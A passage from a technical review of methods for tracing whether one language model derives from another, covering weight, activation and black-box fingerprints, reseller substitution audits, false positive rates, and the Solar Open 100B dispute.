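The main test used 55 pairs of models built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GhostSpec's best F1 score was 0.987 (F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are related with the share of related pairs that the test flags). The researchers chose each method's threshold to maximize F1 on those same 55 pairs, which inflates every method's score. More worryingly, GhostSpec gave a score of 0.78 out of 1 to Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which Meta and Alibaba developed separately. It gave 0.93 to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B,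 a pair whose relationship is in dispute.

Singular values are robust because they discard much of the information in a matrix. A matrix with 2.83 and 1.41 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same singular values as the 2×2 example but is otherwise very different. Separately trained models of similar design may have singular values that decrease in a similar pattern, in which case the fingerprint can't tell them apart. Accusers have relied on even simpler quantities, such as the standard deviation of each layer's weights in the case against Huawei and the LayerNorm weights in the case against the Korean company Upstage.

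Zhang and colleagues' method, SELF, uses the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, as GhostSpec does, and adds a second invariant, the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a square matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Shuffling the hidden units leaves W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged because the shuffle cancels out inside the product. The paired changes inside attention turn it into Cᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)C⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues.

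The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, for a total of 4,096 numbers. SELF scales each list of 256 values to unit length and adds up the absolute differences between the two models, so a lower total means a closer match. In the first experiment, every model related to Llama-2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B was less than 21 from its parent, and every unrelated model was more than 34 away. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 24, the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models that Shao and colleagues had collected. Some descendants fall just under the threshold, such as a version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion weights, which was 23.25 from its parent.

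The choice of weights matters greatly. With the query and key weights of the first eight layers, the closest unrelated model was 11.3 further away than the most distant descendant. With the last eight layers this margin was −10.3, so some unrelated models looked closer than real descendants. The value and output weights of the first eight layers gave a margin of −8.1. GhostSpec bases half of its score on the value and output weights, which may be a mistake, although it uses a different normalisation.

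### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of numbers whose rows stand for the same things but whose columns don't correspond. Call the tables X and Y, and first subtract each column's average from its entries. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In words, it works out how alike every pair of rows is within each table, which gives one grid of similarities per table, and then takes the cosine similarity of the two grids. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering or rotating a table's columns doesn't change how alike its rows are, so it doesn't change the score.

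Suppose each table has three rows and one column. The first contains 1, 2 and 6, which become −2, −1 and 3 after subtracting the average. The second contains 5, 4 and 0, which become 2, 1 and −3. CKA is (−14)² / (14 × 14) = 1, because the centered tables differ only in sign. A third table containing 4, 1 and 4 becomes 1, −2 and 1, and its score against the first is 3² / (14 × 6) = 0.11. With one column, CKA is the squared correlation, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form.

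The standard CKA formula is biased toward high scores when columns far outnumber rows. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got a CKA of 0.976. With so many columns, each row resembles itself strongly and the other rows hardly at all. The two grids of row similarities that CKA compares then both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even when the data are unrelated. For random tables with n rows and d columns, the score is about d / (d + n), here 8,192 / 8,392. An unbiased version of the formula, which sets the diagonal to zero and corrects for the number of rows, brought the score down to 0.001.

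### Matching the hidden units first

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with HuRef, applies the unbiased version of CKA to the weights themselves. In its weight tables, each row is a hidden unit and each column is one of the dimensions that attention uses internally. Rotating the columns does not change the CKA score, but the rows must be in the same order in both tables, so the investigator first has to undo any shuffling of the hidden units.

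1. Take the embedding tables of both models, and keep only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Each column lists one hidden unit's value for every token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of the parent's table and every column of the suspect's.
3. Pair the columns one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it without trying every pairing.
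4. Reorder the parent's query and key weights to match. Where a matched pair had a negative similarity, reverse that unit's sign.
5. Compute the unbiased CKA for each layer's query weights and key weights, and average the results without their signs.

Suppose the parent's unit 1 has a similarity of 0.10 to the suspect's unit 1 and −0.97 to its unit 2, while the parent's unit 2 has similarities of 0.95 and 0.20 to the same two units. Pairing the units in order gives a total absolute similarity of 0.30, and swapping them gives 1.92. The algorithm therefore swaps them and reverses the sign of the parent's unit 1. When two models have different numbers of layers, a second assignment pairs the layers.

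AWM perfectly separated the test set's 60 related pairs, which covered six kinds of modification, from its 90 unrelated pairs. On a scale where identical models score 100, no unrelated pair scored above 1.5. Most descendants scored far higher, and 14 of the 16 Llama 2 descendants in one test scored at least 97.7. The hardest case was Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's pruned and retrained version of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored only about 4, which was still 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average.

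Even if the 90 unrelated pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, and the evidence is weaker still because the pairs come from just 20 models. Ritch also found a probable mistake among the related pairs. The test set's description lists a reasoning model from NVIDIA as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own page names a different, smaller parent.

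AWM also assumes that a disguiser can only shuffle, rescale or reverse the hidden units. A normalisation step before each part of a layer multiplies every unit by its own learned scale, so a rotation that mixed the units would ordinarily change the model's answers. But a disguiser can first fold those scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, and then rotate the units without changing the answers. Pairing units one to one can't undo a rotation, because each new unit is a mixture of many old ones.

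Spanner avoids this problem by folding in the scales itself. It then multiplies by the embeddings of shared tokens, as HuRef does, which cancels rotations as well as shuffles. Each layer becomes one long list of numbers, and Spanner measures the angle between the spaces spanned by the two models' layers. Reordering or duplicating layers therefore has no effect. When Ritch deleted 4 of a model's 28 layers, Spanner measured exactly the angle that theory predicted, arccos √(24/28) = 0.3876. On AWM's test set, at a false positive rate of 1%, Spanner identified 58 of the 60 related pairs. One of the two it missed was the pair Ritch considers mislabelled.

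### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes a prompt. *REEF* (2024) compares two models' activations instead of their weights. It usually takes 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and records each model's activations for the last token of each question after layer 18. Each question becomes one row in a table for each model, so the rows already match and the investigator doesn't have to pair hidden units.

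REEF rarely misses a descendant. Tang and colleagues measured a REEF score of 0.998 for Llemma after 700 billion tokens of further training, a case where HuRef's second score had fallen to 0.02. But unrelated models also score highly. REEF's suggested threshold of 0.5 classified all 672 unrelated pairs in their main test as related.

Part of the cause is the bias in CKA, since REEF applies the standard formula to matrices with far more columns than rows. Even after correcting for this bias, seven separately pretrained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, averaging 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46, so training raises the similarity above what the shared architecture alone produces. Models that learn from similar text seem to develop similar activations, even though their weights remain unrelated. In one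 comparison, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was closer to Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

The choice of prompts also changes the scores. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 with TruthfulQA prompts, but 0.59 to 0.68 with prompts from SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The low TruthfulQA scores contradict Tang and colleagues' result with the same dataset, layer and number of prompts. The two teams tested mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 clearly isn't safe.

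Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, looks at how the activations change from layer to layer, which they call the computational trajectory. For each prompt and layer it records three numbers:

- the length of the change the layer makes to the list, divided by the length of the list before that change
- the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's
- the distance between the list after this layer and the list at the start.

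If a list has a length of 10 and the layer changes it by 2, the first number is 0.2. If the next layer's ratio is 0.1, its second number is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Shuffling or rotating the hidden units doesn't change lengths or distances, so it doesn't change any of the three numbers.

TrFP then subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer, because much of a typical profile may be common to every prompt and would hide the differences. It pairs layers by relative depth, so the middle of a 32-layer model is compared with the middle of a 48-layer one. It then averages the cosine similarity of the three numbers over prompts and layers. Scores fluctuated with 10 to 20 prompts but were stable with 100 to 200.

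The main test compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 classified all 770 pairs correctly. CREF and AttnDiff, two of the other activation methods that Tang and colleagues tested, correctly identified only 2.1% and 28.6% of the unrelated pairs. But the comparison of methods left out AWM, GhostSpec and SELF, so it doesn't show that trajectories work better than the best tests of weights.

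TrFP also requires the investigator to keep the test prompts secret, as a developer must hide the triggers of an embedded mark, even though nobody planted the trait TrFP measures. When Tang and colleagues trained a model to evade the test on a known set of prompts, the score on those prompts fell towards −1, while the score on the owner's private prompts stayed above 0.5. Other activation methods compare a single direction, such as the one associated with refusing harmful requests.

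### What each method needs

None of these methods requires identical architectures, but they tolerate different amounts of mismatch.

| Method | What it compares | Runs the model? | Differences it allows | Reported size or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, second score | Token-by-token tables built from the weights | no | Different widths, but the same number of layers | 384 MiB per model |
| GhostSpec | Singular values of attention products | no | Different numbers of layers, some differences in width | Not timed against the others |
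| SELF | Singular values and eigenvalues from the first eight layers | no | Different widths and numbers of layers | 4,096 numbers per model |
| AWM | Query and key weights, after matching units | no | Different widths and numbers of layers, with some shared vocabulary | Under 30 seconds per pair |
| REEF | Activations at one layer | yes | Different widths | About 3 MiB for Llama-2-7B |
| TrFP | Size of the change at each layer | yes | Different widths and numbers of layers | 0.07 MiB for Llama-2-7B |

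Time per pair matters little in a dispute over two models, but it matters much more in a search of a whole site, because a thousand models make 499,500 pairs. AWM repeats its matching for every pair. Ritch timed it on models with 8 billion weights and estimated that comparing a thousand of them would take 86 days and cost $3,704 on one rented graphics processor. Spanner processes each model once and then compares the stored results in milliseconds, so the same job would take about 17 hours and cost about $30. An investigator could sensibly screen many models with Spanner and then run AWM on the closest few.

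Like Spanner, the other methods that read the weights can't detect distillation. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B's weights and also learned from the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. SELF measured its distance from Llama-2-7B as 0.44, but its distances from the other two as 56.5 and 44.6, above the threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a negative result doesn't rule out copying through outputs.

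A similarity score is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model is the parent, and two siblings can score as highly as a parent and its child. Ritch points to other methods that estimate the direction of descent from statistics such as kurtosis, which describes how often a layer's weights take extreme values. All of these comparisons need white-box access, or at least the suspect model's internal activations.

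## Taking a fingerprint from a model's answers

An investigator who has only black-box access to a service, and suspects that it runs a descendant of Alder, can't compare weights. If Alder's developer planted no triggers before release, the investigator has to work from ordinary replies:

1. Choose the probes, which are the prompts that serve as test questions. A good probe gets different answers from different models, but the same answer every time from the same model.
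2. Deal with the settings. The temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. If the service lets users set the temperature, use 0. Otherwise, send each probe several times, and test the reference models under many settings to allow for whatever the service uses.
3. Send each probe in a new conversation and save the replies.
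4. Collect replies to the same probes from the source model and from unrelated models, and work out whether the suspect is unusually close to the source.
5. Count the queries. Services charge for them and limit them, and an operator who notices a run of odd questions may block them.

In *SoK*'s comparison, even the best method that used only a model's replies missed most descendants at a strict threshold. Several newer methods are meant to do better.

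### Teaching a classifier to recognise replies

Security tools can identify a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network messages and watching how it reacts. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) applied this idea to language models. They searched about 50 candidate prompts for a small set that works well together and chose eight. The candidates included questions about who created the model, harmful requests that show how it refuses, and sentences that mix languages. Models often misstate their identity, usually because their developers trained them on another model's replies. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, identified itself as GPT-3. Such wrong answers still help identify a model if it gives them consistently.

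A neural network with about 8 million weights takes the eight prompts and replies as input and predicts which model wrote the replies. To prepare it for services with unknown settings, the researchers simulated many applications, combining 60 system prompts (standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation) with temperatures between 0 and 1. From eight replies, LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. A second form of the tool stores a numerical signature for each known model, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

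Recognising a version is a different task from finding descendants. The training for the second form pushes the signatures of any two versions apart, even if one descends from the other. Pasquini and colleagues count it as a success that LLMmap distinguishes two Phi-3-medium models that differ in how much text they accept. By the same logic, a good version detector should separate Alder-Law from Alder, two models that a lineage test should group together.

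### Turning agreement into a hypothesis test

The right threshold for a similarity score depends on how heavily someone has changed the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) avoids a fixed threshold by testing whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent more often than with independent models of the same kind, called control models.

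The tester samples short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". It sends them to every model and records only the first token of each reply. The similarity μ of two models is the share of prompts on which those tokens match. For each control model i, a z-test then checks whether μ is higher than the control's similarity μᵢ. In the usual form of this test,

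z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T),

where T is the number of prompts and p is the average of the two similarities. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two true similarities were equal.

Several tests give several chances of a false alarm, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of m with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it passes every comparison. Suppose a suspect's first token matches Alder's on 620 of 1,000 prompts:

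| Control model | Matches with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.00000003 | 0.0167 |
| B | 540 | 0.00015 | 0.025 |
| C | 560 | 0.0032 | 0.05 |

The suspect passes the test, but with the same percentages on only 200 prompts, the p-value for control C would be 0.11 and the test would not find descent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. The 5% limit covers only errors caused by the random choice of prompts. If the control models are a poor match, for instance general models in a test of a coding model, any other coding model may look like a relative. The researchers acknowledge that they can estimate this error only by experiment.

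### Sensitivity to small changes in wording

Two models can answer a question similarly but respond differently when someone rewords it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's answers change with rewording, using a method called ZeroPrint. The method takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with similar ones. It sends the two originals and eight variants 20 times each, for a total of 200 queries.

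A separate model converts every prompt and reply into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and ZeroPrint averages the lists for the 20 replies. A regression then estimates how the reply's numbers change when the prompt's numbers change. If the prompt and reply were each represented by one number, the estimate would be a single slope. For example, if two rewordings shift the prompt by 0.1 and 0.2 and the reply by 0.3 and 0.5, the best-fitting slope through zero is (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 2.6. The fingerprint is a table of 768 × 768 slopes, and the score is the correlation between the source model's table and the suspect model's.

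Shao and colleagues argue that slopes reveal more about a model's weights than answers do, because the nonlinear functions inside a network remove information from its output. Their proof covers a single neuron and relies on an approximation, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee anything about a whole model.

On the model collection from *SoK*, ZeroPrint reached an AUC of 0.720. AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, and guessing gives 0.5. LLMmap reached 0.632, and REEF, which reads activations, reached 0.896. At a false positive rate of 1%, ZeroPrint found 36.6% of the descendants and LLMmap found 25.3%. The small gain is unsurprising, since four variants per prompt provide very little data for estimating nearly 590,000 slopes. With 14 variants, ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778. With one reply per prompt instead of 20, it fell to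 0.607.

### Shared wrong answers

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, give models multiple-choice questions, so that differences in phrasing no longer matter. Each question has four possible answers, and a model's choices divide the set of questions into four regions. A descendant should inherit most of the boundaries between these regions. To find revealing questions, Stemma starts with 3,000 from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and does the following:

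1. It puts each question to the source model four times, rotating the options so that each answer appears once under every letter.
2. It keeps the questions on which the source gives the same wrong answer more than half the time.
3. It drops those on which an unrelated model gives that wrong answer at least half the time.
4. It ranks the rest by how strongly the source prefers its answer and how rarely the unrelated model shares it, and keeps the top 40.

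Right answers are poor evidence of lineage because capable models share them. Scholars who reconstruct a manuscript's history similarly reason that two copies with the same unusual mistake probably have a common ancestor. The method is named after the family trees these scholars draw.

The investigator puts the 40 questions to the suspect model in all four orders and counts how many of the 160 replies match the source's choice. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its chat version made the same choice as the source on 39 of the 40 questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

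Across 770 pairs from 56 models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. The test counted siblings as related, so a high score points to a family rather than a particular parent. Stemma also needs more than 160 queries, because it first tries up to six question formats on 100 other questions to find one that the suspect answers cleanly, which can add 600 prompts. Because MMLU is public, an operator could train a model to change its answers to such questions, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions.

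### Traces of the random starting weights

Before pretraining, a random number generator sets a model's weights, starting from a value called the seed. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that even untrained models predict some tokens more often than others. When they gave an untrained model 10,000 sequences of random tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary accounted for 80% of its next-token predictions. Models with different seeds predicted different tokens most often.

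Training overwrites nearly all of this, but a faint agreement in ranking survives. If the untrained model gives a token more probability after one random sequence than after another, the trained model is slightly more likely to do the same. The average rank correlation was only about 0.006. With 10,000 sequences, a single token typically shows a correlation of about 0.007 in either direction by chance, so 0.006 for one token is not evidence of shared lineage. If 100 tokens gave independent evidence, their average would typically differ from zero by only 0.0007 by chance, and 0.006 would stand out clearly. SeedPrints therefore pools the outputs that both models rate lowest on average, and it reports a shared lineage if their correlations are significantly higher than those between sets of random numbers (p < 0.01).

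The researchers trained four small models from different seeds on the same text in the same order. Each matched its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.008, and none matched those of another model. They also charge that earlier fingerprints follow training data and not ancestry. To show this, they trained one model further on program code, did the same with a model from a different seed, and asked each older method which of the two descended from the first. All the older methods missed the true descendant at a threshold of 0.8:

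| Method | Descendant trained on code | Unrelated model trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each layer's weights | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| REEF | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| HuRef, first score | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| HuRef, second score | 0.123 | 0.026 |

The criticism holds for REEF, which scored the unrelated model higher than the true descendant, and for the standard deviations, which barely separated the two. When the further training used children's stories instead, the standard deviations also gave an unrelated model 0.950. But HuRef put the true descendant well ahead on both scores. It failed because its threshold was fixed, and a reference set could have corrected that.

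In the ICLR version of their paper, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that tests on fine-tuned models are the easy case and may give "a false sense of safety". On 696 pairs of public models, SeedPrints had an AUC of 0.992 and the standard-deviation method had 0.995, so the advantage of SeedPrints is in early training and under large shifts in data.

SeedPrints doesn't work through an ordinary interface because it feeds the model random numbers in place of words and reads either the score of every token or the model's internal numbers. Its p-value has a narrow meaning because the baseline consists of random numbers, not unrelated trained models.

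### System prompts and sampling settings

Developers train chat models on text in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each message begins. Some layouts also insert a system prompt automatically. Base models, which have had no chat training, normally receive plain text. An investigator who asks a base model and a chat service the same question is therefore sending them different inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested Stemma and four other methods, first with plain text for every model and then with each model's usual layout. In a third test, they ran seven chat models under 11 other deployment settings each, including a role-play prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, added documents, and different temperatures. The table gives the share of related pairs that each method found at a false positive rate of 1%, except for LLMPrint, which never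 found more than 8.2%.

| Method | Plain text for all | Usual layouts | Varied deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| ZeroPrint | 13.3% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Agreement on the first token | 81.6% | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| Stemma | 89.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% |

Agreement on the first token is an excellent signal when the inputs are the same, but a weak one otherwise. This result may understate how well the provenance test works, because Zhang and colleagues used the raw agreement rate and left out the control models. A change of layout should lower the suspect's agreement with the controls as well as with the source, so the full test might be less affected. The third column isn't strictly comparable with the second because it includes extra suspects with unmodified weights.

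Random sampling is a separate problem because a different token early in a reply changes everything after it. These differences can grow larger in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that LLMmap and ZeroPrint got worse as the temperature rose. At a temperature of 0.6, LLMmap's AUC for descendants of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.507, about the same as guessing.

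Their own method, TOPF, calculates how probable each token of the suspect's reply is according to the source model and three unrelated models, and a trained network compares the resulting patterns rather than the texts. The investigator needs the source's weights but only text from the suspect. With Qwen3-8B as the source, TOPF found 68.5% of the descendants using three prompts and 88.9% using 20, at a false positive rate of 3%. Results varied between sources, from 54.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B.

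### Models that pick up another model's style

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect a reply. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied this effect in the resale of access to commercial models. A dishonest reseller could send the first four turns to the model the customer is paying for and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because the software resends the whole conversation with every message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

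Tian trained a classifier to tell 11 models apart and set it to flag replies that didn't look like the claimed model's. The table shows the share of a substitute's fifth-turn replies that the classifier flagged. In the first column of results, the substitute had written the whole conversation. In the second, it had taken over from the claimed model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Own conversation | After taking over | After taking over, classifier retrained |
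|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Retraining the classifier on conversations in which one model had taken over from another recovered part of the lost performance for five of the six pairs. It didn't help when MiniMax, which was absent from the classifier's training data, replaced Sonnet. The size of the effect also depends on the claimed model, since two of the three models substituted for Sol remained easy to detect.

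To find the cause, Tian kept the fifth question fixed and changed only the earlier replies. When the substitute took over from the claimed model, the classifier's log-odds for the claimed model rose by 6.52 on average, a roughly 680-fold increase in the odds. This shift shrank by 2.73 or 4.33, depending on the rewriter, when another model restated the earlier replies in its own words. Rewriting them in a third model's style pulled the substitute towards that third model. The substitute was therefore imitating style and copying little text, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared in the earlier conversation. The shift was still present six turns later.

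Probes that ask for a random number avoid this weakness and caught every substitute, because a model's number choices don't follow the style of the conversation. But those choices change as a conversation grows. Gemma-3-27B's "random digit" was 3 in 94% of replies in new conversations and 7 in 77% of replies in long ones. With a threshold set on new conversations, the probes wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. Such probes are also easy to spot. A simple filter recognised 98% of common test questions while mistaking 1% of real requests for tests, so a reseller could send only the questions it recognised to the genuine model.

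### Ranking a reply among references

Both failures come from comparing a reply that depends on the conversation with a reference that doesn't. Tian's remedy, Lineup, takes its references from the same conversation. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times, scores those replies and the reseller's for how much they resemble the claimed model, and finds where the reseller's reply ranks among them.

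With 19 references, an honest reseller's reply is one of 20 replies from the same model under the same conditions. Each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so an auditor who reports a substitution whenever the reseller's reply scores lowest will wrongly accuse an honest reseller 5% of the time. This rate is the same for any scoring method, but a poor method makes substitutes harder to catch.

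Nineteen references for every turn would be expensive, so Tian used four. An honest reply then comes last one time in five, which is too often to count as evidence. Lineup therefore adds a random element. Ties aside, it computes

u = (number of references scoring below the reply + V) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of references and V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest reseller, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A reply that comes last among four references gets a u between 0 and 0.2, which is below 0.05 a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score would therefore catch only 25% of substitutes from one turn.

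The auditor makes up for this by combining several turns with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln u across them. One turn with u = 0.1 gives 4.6, short of the 5.99 needed for significance at 5%. Four such turns give 18.4, above the 15.5 needed for four turns.

Tian tested Lineup on 160 honest sessions and 240 sessions with substitute models, using four turns and 16 reference replies per session. Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest sessions and detected 81% of the substitute sessions. Detection rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 57%, when MiniMax replaced Sol, to 97%. Each audit cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. An ordinary threshold on the same classifier detected 77%, but Tian had to set it using honest sessions from the same time and configuration, which auditors rarely have.

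Lineup depends on the references being comparable to the replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. The auditor also has to keep the score secret. In tests on open models, a reseller who generated eight replies and sent the one that scored best cut the detection rate from 90% to 78%. If a reseller replaces only some turns at random, the auditor needs more turns. With a quarter of the turns replaced, Lineup caught about 35% of the sessions after eight turns.

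### Checking a service and tracing ancestry

If a reseller promises Alder but serves Alder-Law, a check on the service should report a difference because the customer isn't getting the promised model. A lineage test should report a match because Alder-Law descends from Alder. Lineup tests for any difference beyond chance, so a rejection doesn't show whether the served model descends from the promised one. A high Stemma score doesn't prove that customers are getting the model they paid for, because fine-tuned and quantised versions would also score high.

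Even checking the service requires deciding which differences matter. In Tian's tests on open models, the classifier score rarely flagged a new temperature or weights stored in 8 bits, but a score based on exact token probabilities flagged every session after the temperature changed. The probability score suits a contract that specifies the exact configuration, but it would be useless for lineage, where some change is normal.

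An auditor checking a reseller can usually get a reference by sending the official model the same conversation at the same time. An investigator tracing ancestry compares models that are supposed to differ, so they need a reference set of known model families instead. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of earlier replies, but the operator's system prompt still comes before every answer. The investigator usually can't see that prompt, so they can't give it to the reference models.

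## Deciding whether a match shows descent

If a test matches a suspect model to Alder, the model may have inherited Alder's weights, but the match could also come from chance, a similar design or the same training text. An investigator needs to know how often the test reports a match for models that don't descend from Alder. The investigator finds this rate differently for embedded marks and similarity scores.

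### Error rates by design and by measurement

The developer of an embedded mark can calculate the chance of a lucky match before testing any suspect. Say Alder's developer planted ten triggers and drew a reply for each one, separately and at random, from 256 options. An unrelated model will give some answer to each trigger, and the chance that it is the one the developer drew is 1 in 256. The chance of exactly m matches is then

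P(m) = C(10, m) × (1/256)^m × (255/256)^(10 − m),

where C(10, m) is the number of ways to choose m triggers out of ten. Adding up the terms gives the chance that an unrelated model reaches a given number of matches:

| Matches out of ten | Chance for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.8% |
| 2 or more | about 7 in 10,000 |
| 3 or more | about 7 in a million |

Three correct replies are therefore strong evidence, even if fine-tuning has erased the other seven. Longer replies are stronger evidence. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a trigger whose reply is the random string "586a99". The chance of guessing each hexadecimal digit is one in 16, so the chance of guessing all six is about one in 17 million.

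The calculation requires no information about other models, because the randomness comes from the developer's draw. But it requires a separate draw for each trigger. In the early method whose ten triggers all led to the Japanese word for "hedgehog", the developer made only one draw, so a model that tended to respond to gibberish prompts with that word would match on all ten. The calculation also fails if someone picks the prompts after seeing the suspect's replies, which is a way of forging a mark.

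No formula gives the false positive rate of a similarity score. The investigator has to score many unrelated pairs of models and see how often they pass the threshold, so the size of the reference set limits how low a rate they can claim. If none of n independent pairs passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 7 in a million would take about 430,000 independent pairs with none passing. Pairs that share a model aren't independent. For example, twelve models make 66 pairs, but one unusual model affects 11 of them.

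### Why most matches in a wide search are false

If an investigator screens 50,000 models for descendants of Alder and 1 in 500 is one, there are 100 descendants and 49,900 other models. A similarity test with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate finds 98 of the descendants and wrongly flags 499 other models. Only 98 of the 597 matches, about one in six, are therefore correct. The table compares this with the ten triggers, assuming that they also detect 98% of descendants, which may be optimistic after heavy retraining.

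| Test | Descendants found | Other models flagged | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, 1% false positives | 98 | 499 | 16% |
| Two or more triggers out of ten | 98 | 34 | 74% |
| Three or more triggers out of ten | 98 | fewer than 1 | 99.6% |

Odds are often easier to work with. A match on this similarity test multiplies the odds of descent by 98, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. In the search, the odds start at 1 to 499 and rise to about 1 to 5. If someone has already found the parent's name in a configuration file and judges the odds of descent to be even, the same match raises them to 98 to 1. The match would therefore justify an accusation in the second case but only further investigation in the first.

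The starting odds are uncertain. They are much higher for a popular base model than for an obscure one, and they depend on which models the investigator chose to screen. Accidental matches in large collections have also received little study, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* lists them among the problems that need further work.

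### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean company Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar Open was a candidate in a South Korean government programme to build national models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry in charge looks for random starting weights and a complete training record, and it disqualifies any model that reuses trained weights.

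Ko's evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. In these models, each LayerNorm step has 4,096 learned scales and multiplies each hidden unit by one of them. Ko compared the two models' scales by cosine similarity and first reported 96.8%.

The scales start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose one model's scales are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and another's are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting each list's average leaves −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for one model and 0.1, −0.1 and 0 for the other. The cosine similarity of these differences, called the Pearson correlation, is −0.5. If the values in two unrelated lists vary by about 23% around their averages, the expected cosine similarity before subtracting the averages is 1 / (1 + 0.23²), or 0.95.

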